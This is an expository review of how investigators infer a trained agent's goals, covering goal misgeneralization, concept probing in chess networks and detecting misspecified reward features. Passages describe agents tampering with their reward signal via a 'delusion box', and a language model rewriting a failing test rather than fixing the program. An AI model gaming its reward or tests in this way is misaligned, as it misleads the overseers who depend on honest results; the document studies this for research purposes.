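Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer an agent's costs without a model of its sensor. They study agents that gather evidence until they decide to stop, such as a web user deciding whether to click on an advertisement. The investigator watches the agent in several environments with different costs for its final decisions, and knows the true state and the final action but not what the agent observed. The method checks whether any set of costs would make the agent's strategy in each environment at least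 as good there as the strategies it used in the others. If so, it returns every such set.

This avoids guessing what the agent saw, but it requires the agent's sensor to be equally accurate in every environment. To test whether a goal concerns observations, the investigator has to change the sensor, which violates that requirement.

### Do agents learn to pursue the signal?

One argument that advanced agents will pursue goals about their observations comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). It considers theoretical agents with a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its own inputs as it likes. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises the argument for a reinforcement-learning agent, whose observations include its reward. Using the box gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 on every step, while acting without it gives a lower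 average, so the agent chooses the box if it thinks one is likely enough to exist.

How likely the agent must be to find a box for a search to be worthwhile depends on its discount factor. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step without the box, would earn 0.1 more per step with it, and thinks a one-step search has a 1% chance of finding one. With a discount factor of 0.999, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, slightly more than the 0.9 it gives up by searching. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected gain is only about 0.1, so the search isn't worthwhile.

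Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that seek to predict their observations, but not about agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the signal from what it is supposed to measure. ("Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward signal.) An unknown true utility function assigns a value to each state. The agent doesn't receive the resulting "inner" reward ř, but only an observed reward

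r = d(ř),

where the function d depends on the state. If the sensor works, d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has modified the sensor to report 1 at all times, d turns every inner reward into 1. An agent that values r has a reason to make that modification. An agent that values ř, and treats r only as evidence about it, does not, because a sensor that always reports 1 provides no evidence.

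An agent that receives only observations can still have a goal about the world. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent uses its observations to build a model of the environment and computes its utility from the state of the model. Such an agent has no reason to use the delusion box if its model correctly predicts that the box will change only its inputs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading.

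These arguments concern agents whose goals the theorists specified, so they don't establish which goal training produces. Ring and Orseau's agent maximises its reward by definition, whereas many trained networks never receive the reward as an input. The learning algorithm uses the reward only to adjust the network. Such a network could still pursue its reward if it had learned that a scoring process exists, which a language model might learn from text about how such models are trained.

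Which goal the agent learns also depends on what it encountered in training. Suppose the training reward is 1 for each frame that reads "clean". If the robot never turns the camera during training, the goals of having a clean room and of seeing "clean" frames lead to equally good policies, so the reward doesn't favour either, and the network's inductive biases determine which one the robot learns. If the robot turns the camera, it earns 10 instead of 9, and the learning algorithm reinforces whatever led it to do so. If the designers instead compute the reward from the simulator's record of the room, turning the camera earns nothing and training discourages it.

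*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes testing ordinary reinforcement-learning agents with a delusion box, which experimenters can attach to any environment. The paper considers it more valuable to build environments where the opportunity for delusion arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where an agent can alter the light around it. To learn about the goal an agent already has, an investigator should add the box after training and stop updating the network, because an agent that trains with the box may learn to use it.

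The paper also discusses training in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes. An investigator could adapt this into a second test by telling the agent in advance which episodes count towards its score. An agent that pursues the recorded score would have no reason to work on the other episodes, but an agent that pursues the task would still have one.

Tampering with a score can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a language model rewarded in training for passing software tests rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program. It might want a high score, it might think the user only wants the tests to pass, or it might be repeating an action that training reinforced, without any view about scores or users. Convincing the model that nobody is recording a score removes its reason to rewrite the test only if it wants a high score. Explaining that the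 user needs a working program should lead the model to fix the program if it had misunderstood the user. But a model that wants a high score might also fix the program, if it takes the explanation as a sign that someone will penalise it for rewriting the test.

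## Do the investigator's features match the concepts the agent has learned?

An investigator can be right that an agent's goal concerns the world but describe the world in terms the agent doesn't use. Features such as "on lava" or "has the key" are human concepts. A network trained by reinforcement learning picks up whatever distinctions help it get reward, and these needn't match the investigator's features.

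### Missing, split and merged concepts

An agent may rely on a concept that the investigator doesn't have. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent in a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solved the task consistently, and because its policy was a decision tree, the researchers could read it. The agent had learned to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. Neither rule involved the goal square. An investigator with only the features "at the goal" and "on lava" could not represent a reward for keeping the left side clear.

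The agent's concepts may also be finer than the investigator's. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero. They approximated each layer by a sum of a few active features, then compared some of these features with hand-written rules. One feature fired only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, but on just 8.6% of such squares. Lin and colleagues attribute gaps like this to splitting, in which the network divides up what the human rule treats as one category. Their method may exaggerate the effect, because it sets all but the largest activations to zero.

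An agent's concepts may also be broader than the investigator's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, speculate that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, may sometimes represent "bishop or knight" where a person would keep the two apart. The evidence is weak, because pieces were only slightly harder to identify in the part of the network that estimates who is winning, and the difference wasn't significant.

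Merging is a milder problem for an investigator than splitting. A reward with separate weights for bishops and knights can express a goal about their total number by weighting them equally. But if the agent makes a distinction that the features leave out, no choice of weights can express that distinction.

Finally, the investigator and the agent may seem to share a concept but apply it to different things. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect keys in a maze and use them to open chests. The screen showed the keys it was holding as pictures in the top right corner, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to collect those pictures. To the investigator, a key is an object in the maze that opens a chest. The agent's category apparently also included the pictures, so the investigator's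 "key" feature would describe the agent's goal in most runs but not in these.

### Four games with the right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues ran four such experiments in games adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The demonstrators were networks trained by reinforcement learning on screen images. The researchers trained each agent in levels where two things coincided, then tested it in levels that separated them.

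| Game | Training levels | Behaviour in the test | Feature the learned goal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | Runs to the end, often skipping the coin | Horizontal position |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | Goes to the corner | Position in the maze |
| Maze with a line | The target is always a yellow diagonal line | Chooses a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time | Colour, separate from shape |
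| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | With twice as many keys as chests, collects all the keys before opening the last chest | Keys collected, separate from chests opened |

The reward function was correct in all four games, but it had no separate term for what the agent pursued, as with the shield-gathering agents. The missing features are all ordinary, though, and an investigator could have included any of them.

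Knowing which feature to include is harder. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which in training lies next to a wall at the end of the level. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists several goals that would do equally well in training, including going to the end of the level, picking up the coin and going to the end, and always moving right. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ran past it, which counts against the second goal but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

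Langosco and colleagues therefore let the agent pass through the end wall. It continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. A feature for touching the wall would have fitted the earlier behaviour perfectly but wrongly predicted the result of this test.

The same network contained a second proxy for the coin. The learning algorithm trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, to guide the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to states just to the left of the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. Because the actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, an investigator who read the agent's goal from the critic would wrongly predict that the agent stops at the wall, or turns back after passing through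 it.

The coin still had some effect on the actor's behavior. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than that. A feature set with only horizontal position would capture most of the learned goal, but the best fit would also need a small weight on coins.

They also proposed a formal test of whether a policy is competently pursuing a goal or merely failing. It compares how well the behaviour fits a mixture of goal-seeking agents with how well it fits a mixture of fixed policies without goals. They tried it on gridworld trajectories they had generated, with one candidate goal for each accessible square. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck. However, the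 result depends on the candidate goals. The wall-following agent isn't heading for any particular square, so the test could classify it as having no goal.

### Later evidence on which features agents learn

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that agents trained in randomly varied gridworlds can still learn the wrong goal. If few levels require different behavior for the two goals, a policy with the wrong goal loses little reward on average. Methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust.

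Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the learned goals of 298 agents. They trained each agent in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. These agents therefore stayed consistent when given unfamiliar choices, and a simple reward could describe what most of them preferred.

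Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. Both teams trained networks on images with the same learning algorithm, so we can't infer a general preference for colour from the earlier result. An investigator who knows which of two correlated features one agent learned can't safely assume that another agent will have learned the same one.

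Brown and Young also found "feature confusion", in which training on one feature changes how much the agent values another. They model the value of an object as

V(φ) = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, w holds ten numbers that change during training, and S is a fixed matrix that describes how the features interact. If w starts at zero, training on an object g gives another object h the value

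V(h) = V(g) × (φₕ · SSᵀφ₉) / (φ₉ · SSᵀφ₉), where φ₉ is the feature list of the training object g.

Leaving colour aside, if the entry of SSᵀ linking crosses and pluses were half the entry for crosses alone, an agent trained on crosses would value pluses half as much as crosses, without ever having seen a plus. A version of the model without such links predicted the agents' choices less well. A linear reward on colours and shapes can still express the resulting preference, but an investigator who assumed that an agent trained on crosses had no interest in pluses would exclude that preference.

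Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. An investigator who takes the features only from an agent's latest training reward can therefore miss a goal the agent learned earlier. Brown and Young used one network design, one kind of maze and a single random seed per agent. They also built every object from the same colours and shapes they used as features, so their study couldn't test what happens when the investigator's list lacks the agent's concept.

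### Looking for the goal inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looked at squares where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes.

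Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82% accuracy: from the corner to the cheese, from the agent to the cheese in a straight line, and from the agent to the cheese along the path. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after allowing for path length, which is odd for an agent that has to walk round walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. A feature set with cheese, the corner and path length would seem complete to most people, but it would leave out straight-line distance.

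About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. The preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze.

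The control was only partial. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did. The network must therefore contain mechanisms for finding cheese that the researchers didn't identify.

### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

Mini and colleagues picked out the cheese channels by eye. With a larger network and subtler concepts, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from the network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for a wide range of human chess concepts, from whether a player has both bishops to how safe the king is. Each probe has the form

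g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of 16,384 activations in one layer. For yes/no concepts, a further step turns the result into a probability. McGrath and colleagues fitted w and b on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that discourages using many activations, and tested the probe on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many points in training.

Researchers could predict many human concepts from AlphaZero's internal representation, often more accurately than from the raw board description, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the example of the bishop pair, which was clearest in the middle to late layers and only very late in training. The predictions usually captured a concept only partly, so AlphaZero's representation is close to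 the human concepts but not identical.

Lin and colleagues' study of Leela Chess Zero supports the earlier result with a different method, which didn't start from a list of human concepts. Some of the features they extracted still matched a human concept exactly, such as the location of the opponent's knights, but others matched only roughly. For example, they describe one feature as marking a checkmate threat from the opponent's queen. That threat was present in 67% of the cases where the feature fired, but the feature fired in only 10% of the cases where the threat was present.

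### What a probe shows

A successful probe shows that a linear formula can recover the concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the concept causes anything. The CoinRun agent might well encode the coin's location, in which case a probe would find it even though the agent mostly runs past the coin.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing its activations and observing the effect. Schut and colleagues gave AlphaZero sets of 100 chess puzzles, where each set called for a particular strategic idea, and shifted its activations towards the direction that represented a concept. The shift could help the network solve more puzzles, and it helped most when the direction had accurately identified the concept in other positions.

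But an agent can use a concept without pursuing it. A maze-solving network has to represent where the walls are, and changing that information would change its moves, but walls aren't its goal. Similarly, editing a channel in the cheese experiments may change the network's representation of where the cheese is, rather than its goal.

AlphaZero raises the same difficulty with concepts that look more like goals. McGrath and colleagues used human concepts to predict its estimate of who is winning. They found that material (the total worth of a player's pieces) mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Training rewards only the result of the game, so AlphaZero may favour mobile pieces only because they help it win. An investigator could test this with positions where the winning move makes AlphaZero's pieces less mobile. If AlphaZero plays that move,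 mobility is a means to winning rather than the goal.

### Finding concepts that people don't have

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Schut and colleagues searched for others in four steps:

1. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher all along the chosen line, or lower if the plan was to avoid something.
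3. They used examples of each candidate concept to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if the earlier version then did better on new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's own games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each had 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, and their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions between the two stages, so the study can't rule out that the later puzzles were easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the solutions,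 but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to push the pawns in front of its own king to gain space, which a grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. An investigator could express much of that difference by reweighting familiar features, but a plan that depends on a new combination of ideas would need a new feature.

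### Do capable learners share our categories?

An agent's ontology is the set of categories in which it models the world. In alignment research, the ontology identification problem is the task of locating the things people care about within that ontology. The pessimistic view is that a capable learner's categories may not translate into ours. Training favours distinctions that improve performance, whether or not a person could grasp them, and a large network can track far more of these than a person can. If the network's goal depends on a distinction that people have no concept for, adding more human concepts to the feature set may never capture it.

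Schut and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero, and counted the independent directions in the raw positions and in the network's activations. The raw positions had almost equal counts, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones, but in a late layer the counts were 8,269 and 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts. Overlap with human ideas may also shrink as a learner improves. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports that AlphaZero adopted common human corner sequences in Go during training and later abandoned them, presumably for better moves.

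The opposing position, which John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world makes some categories more useful than others, so very different learners arrive at the same ones. AlphaZero's human-like concepts support this, and when McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed in a very similar way. However, AlphaZero's input already listed each type of piece separately, so it didn't have to discover what a bishop is. Chess-GPT is a better test in this respect because its training data contained only the written moves of games. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that Chess-GPT still represents the board and uses that representation in its computations.

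People can also learn a machine's categories after it has been trained. The grandmasters improved after seeing only a few examples of each concept, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research finding that human Go players have improved by learning from the unconventional play of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor.

Chess and Go are favourable cases for convergence because their rules define a piece, a capture and a win, whereas most real tasks have no such rules for what counts as "clean" or "helpful". A learner also needs a good model of the board to play well, whatever its goal is, so agreement about the board is weak evidence of agreement about goals. The CoinRun actor and critic learned different proxies from the same training, though people have words for both proxies.

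Almost every mismatch in these experiments involved something the researchers could describe, such as a corner, a colour or a wall on the left. This is weaker evidence for the optimistic view than it seems, because researchers can only report concepts they recognise. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their candidate concepts at the teaching step. They expected many of these to be known ideas or quirks of a single position, but the step would also have discarded any concept too difficult to teach.

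## How can an investigator detect that the candidate rewards leave something out?

An investigator who can't name the concept an agent uses may still notice that no candidate reward explains the agent's behaviour well. Bayesian IRL doesn't show this by itself, because it only compares the candidates with one another. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the rationality parameter β to measure how well the candidates fit. If an agent looks almost random under every candidate, its goal is probably not among them.

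### Fitting β together with the weights

The general method appears in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The investigator is a robot arm's program, and the demonstrator is a person who guides the arm by hand. Each candidate is a cost, or negative reward, θ · Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists the feature totals of a trajectory x. The program updates a joint belief b about θ and β:

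P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ · Φ(x̄)), summed over all trajectories x̄

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

Only the product of β and θ matters, so the method fixes the length of θ at 1 to make β comparable across candidates. The program flags a possible omission if the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. Bobu and colleagues call β the program's "situational confidence".

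Suppose the arm can carry a cup along four routes, each low or high and either over a laptop or clear of it. One candidate subtracts 1 for a high route, the other subtracts 1 for passing over the laptop, and β is either 0 or 3. The person takes the high route over the laptop because it is the only one that keeps the cup away from their body. Both candidates give this route a probability of 0.024 if β = 3, and 0.25, the same as every other route, if β = 0. If all four combinations of candidate and β start out equally probable, this demonstration raises the probability of β = 0 to 0.91. The two candidates remain equally probable, so the demonstration provides no information about the table or the laptop.

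Now suppose the route farthest from the person's body is the high one clear of the laptop. The laptop candidate with β = 3 gives this route a probability of 0.48. After five demonstrations of it, the program assigns a 93% probability to the hypothesis that the person wants to protect the laptop and is choosing carefully.

The scale of β depends on the units of the features, so no single threshold works for every task. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated trajectories. The investigator who fitted a β of 1.39 to an agent that never made a mistake had not done this, and so had nothing to compare that value with.

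### A cup, a table and a laptop

In the case studies, twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The three features in the hypothesis space were efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. None measured distance from the person. The program compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories, using 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

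| Instruction to participants | Feature available? | Inference from a single demonstration | Inference from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights, high β | Correct weights, lower β |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every candidate | Still lower β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β, or low β for every candidate | Low β, with a slight lean towards the laptop |
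| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Correct weights, fairly high β |

The method worked as Bobu and colleagues had hoped in the first two cases. In the third, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and for those routes the method returned the wrong goal with high confidence. In the fourth, the feature added up the distance to the table along the whole route, so the best trajectory lowered the cup to table height immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which made them appear to be pursuing the goal carelessly.

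The first case also shows that a fall in β is hard to interpret. The hypothesis space was correct throughout, but the most probable β was about 100 for one good demonstration and about 1 for all twelve together, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

### Learning less from pushes that don't fit

Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push the arm while it is moving. Here the program estimates β from wasted effort:

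β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gives a β of 3.5 if the squared size of u* is 9, but only 0.44 if it is 2. A person who pushes mostly sideways and happens to lower the cup a little probably wasn't trying to lower it.

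In an offline test with twelve people, β was significantly higher when the program's features included the one the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes to correct a missing feature gave β values close to zero, while the other pushes gave a wide range of values.

The user study had twelve participants and compared a robot that learned fully from every push with one that learned less when β was low. In two tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. The researchers showed participants the correct trajectory in advance, then measured how far the robot's final feature totals were from the correct ones and how much its weights changed along the way.

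When the feature was missing, the cautious robot did significantly better on both measures (p = 0.001 and p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly. The cautious robot avoided learning something false, but it didn't learn what participants wanted. They reported less unintended learning with it (p = 0.0046), but didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

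The demonstrators in these tests were all people, apart from a planner that simulated a few trajectories. The method for demonstrations would work the same way on a trained agent's trajectories. But the method for pushes assumes that the demonstrator saves effort, and there is no reason to expect that of a network unless its training encouraged it.

### Why a rich hypothesis space hides the problem

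Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their method is that a wrong hypothesis space can still explain the input fairly well, so the program treats a missing goal as slight noise. This is more likely in a rich space, where some candidate reward will fit almost any single demonstration. At the extreme, a space that allows a separate reward for every state and action contains a reward that reproduces the agent's policy, so β is high whatever the goal is.

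Bobu and colleagues propose using a large and varied set of data. A different wrong candidate may explain each demonstration, but eventually no single candidate explains them all. More demonstrations from similar situations don't help because, as in the laptop example, they all support the same wrong candidate. Their experiments used only three features, so they don't show how much data a richer space would need.

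### Other reasons for a poor fit

A low β has several possible causes, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing reward from a faulty model of how the demonstrator chooses.

**The agent makes real mistakes.** Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, an agent picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if they differ by 1 in value, but only 5% of the time if they differ by 3. An investigator can use the known features to widen the difference in value and check whether errors become rarer as the model predicts. Errors that persist, or that occur only near a certain object, suggest a missing feature or a systematic failing.

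**The agent had fewer options than the investigator assumed.** Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices. If the observer's candidate rewards depend only on price and quantity, the shopper may look irrational instead.

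Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing the best route from a restricted set in gridworlds with lava, then measured how much true reward was lost when the inference assumed a different set. The loss was greatest, averaging 2.06, when each set contained routes that the other lacked and the best route was only in the assumed set. It averaged 0.23 when the assumed set contained every real option and more. In one example, the person took the better of two bad routes, but it was the longest route in the assumed set and crossed the most lava. The inferred reward therefore favored lava and long routes, the opposite of what the person wanted.

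If the investigator has wrongly assumed that an option is unavailable to the agent, the mistake is obvious when the agent chooses it. Otherwise, the investigator can start a trained agent right next to the neglected option and see whether the agent chooses it, or remove the option and check whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. Freedman and colleagues' results suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few.

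**The agent has wrong beliefs.** Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained an agent to reach a reward behind a door that was always closed, so it always needed a key. When tested with the door open, the agent still fetched the key first. Under a reward for reaching the goal quickly, this detour looks like an error. The agent might value keys, or it might act as if the door were still closed. An investigator could remove the door altogether. If the agent still fetches the key, that counts against a mistaken belief about the door, though the agent could also be repeating a habit.

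### Does the agent pursue a goal at all?

A poor fit may also mean that no goal explains the behaviour well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. An "agent" mostly chooses the best action for some goal, while a "device" follows a rule that maps its current input and last action to its next action. Averaging over many goals gives a likelihood M_g for the observed actions, and averaging over many rules gives M_d. With equal priors,

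P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Their test used a gridworld with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device could see only the square in front of it. The researchers supplied the trajectories themselves, so the test involved no trained agent. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory, where lower is better.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
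| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow route shows that a system can perform badly and still look goal-directed. An investigator should also check the absolute fit, because the comparison gives "device" a 92% probability for the random moves, even though assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either description.

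The comparison depends on which goals are on the list, as does the later version of this test by Langosco and colleagues. For the trajectory that switched balloons, the agent description scored 30.3 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change partway. Without that allowance it scored 92.1, which is worse than the device description's score.

An investigator can look for flexibility, for example by blocking the system's usual path. If the system finds a new route to the same place, its behavior is hard to describe with a simple rule. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that several definitions of goal-directedness involve adapting to unfamiliar settings. It also attempts experiments in more complex environments than Orseau and colleagues' gridworlds.

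### Checks that a trained agent permits

An investigator can place a trained agent in environments chosen to expose a feature missing from the candidate rewards. Researchers studying networks trained by reinforcement learning have already tested predictions in new environments and changed one variable at a time.

**Predicting behaviour in new environments.** The investigator fits a reward in some environments, then uses it unchanged to predict what the agent will do in others. Brown and Young's object scores passed this kind of test on most held-out pairs. The candidate "wants the coin" failed for Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent when they moved the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went to coins placed elsewhere, so the same candidate would pass for that agent.

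The prediction needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but this is weak evidence that it sought coins, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have gained its small advantage by avoiding monsters and lava.

A prediction can fail because the agent lacks a capability, even when the candidate rewards include every relevant feature. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent with rewards only in the southern part of a room. It collected 98.6% of rewards there, but 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The agent might be pursuing something other than the reward, or it might never have learned to reach rewards elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues call the latter kind of problem a capability failure, and illustrate it with a CoinRun agent whose screen contrast they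 changed.

Déletang and colleagues also trained two agents to collect a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. During agent A's training, the floor type always indicated where the pill was. Agent B trained on every combination of floor type and pill position. The researchers then changed either the pill's position or the floor type without changing the other.

| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
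|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, floor matching as in A's training | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill placed on the left, floor varied independently | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass, pill varied independently | 0.996 | 0.515 |

The agents behave almost identically until someone separates the two variables. Agent A then turns out to follow the floor, and agent B turns out to follow the pill.

A similar intervention revealed which of two agents relied on internal memory. Both saw a cue at the start of a corridor that indicated which way to turn at the end. One had no internal memory and walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall, the one with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, while the other succeeded at most 10.7% of the time. The push also puts an agent in the same place after different histories,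 and Shehab and colleagues' method needs to compare such cases to detect memory.

**Comparing fitted rewards across environments.** The investigator fits a separate reward in each environment, then a single reward to all the data, and compares the likelihoods. Comparing the weights would be less reliable because the data only partially identify them. This check remains a proposal for trained agents. Déletang and colleagues didn't fit rewards, but agent A shows what the check could reveal.

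Suppose the only feature in the candidate rewards is the pill. In mazes like those in training, agent A goes to the pill about 99% of the time, so the fitted reward for the pill is strongly positive. In mazes where the floor points the other way, the agent almost always avoids the pill, so the fitted reward is strongly negative. Each reward fits its own mazes almost perfectly. If the agent reaches the pill in 99 of 100 runs of the first kind and avoids it in 99 of 100 of the second, the two separate rewards have a combined log-likelihood of about −11. The best single reward gives each choice a 50% probability, for a log-likelihood of about −139. This gap shows that no reward based on the pill alone describes the agent. In other cases, a gap could also come from wrong transition probabilities or from a goal that needs a different kind of reward.

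### Why one perfect fit says little

A good fit is weaker evidence for a hypothesis space the more often an inadequate space would fit equally well. In a single environment, an inadequate space may do so most of the time. If it would fit perfectly in 90% of cases, a perfect fit raises the probability that the space is adequate from 50% to only 53%. More runs of agent A in its training mazes would not help, because the pill and the floor always coincide there.

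A new environment provides stronger evidence if it separates features that used to occur together. If an inadequate space would predict correctly half the time in each of ten independent tests, passing all ten favours the adequate space by about 1,000 to 1. This figure applies only to omissions that the tests could expose. If the walls never change colour, an investigator who varies the pill and the floor learns nothing about whether the agent responds to wall colour.

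Moving the pill was enough to show that it didn't control agent A's choices, and nobody needed to suspect the floor first. Déletang and colleagues point out that identifying the factor that does control them can be much harder.

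## How can missing features be added?

No candidate reward can describe Déletang and colleagues' agent A until the investigator adds a feature for the floor. A new feature can come from the agent's behaviour, a human teacher, a language model or the agent's own network. Most of the evidence concerns the first two sources, and the demonstrations come mainly from planning algorithms and people.

### Building features from simpler ones

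Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from many simple properties, called component features, and join the useful ones with "and". The joined features can express goals that a weighted sum of the components can't, such as avoiding high speeds only when a police car is nearby.

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Find a reward, with one number per state, that makes the example runs optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current features can express.
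2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. The tree asks a series of questions about the component features, and each path through it becomes a new feature.

Components that don't help to explain the reward stay out of the tree, so the method also selects features.
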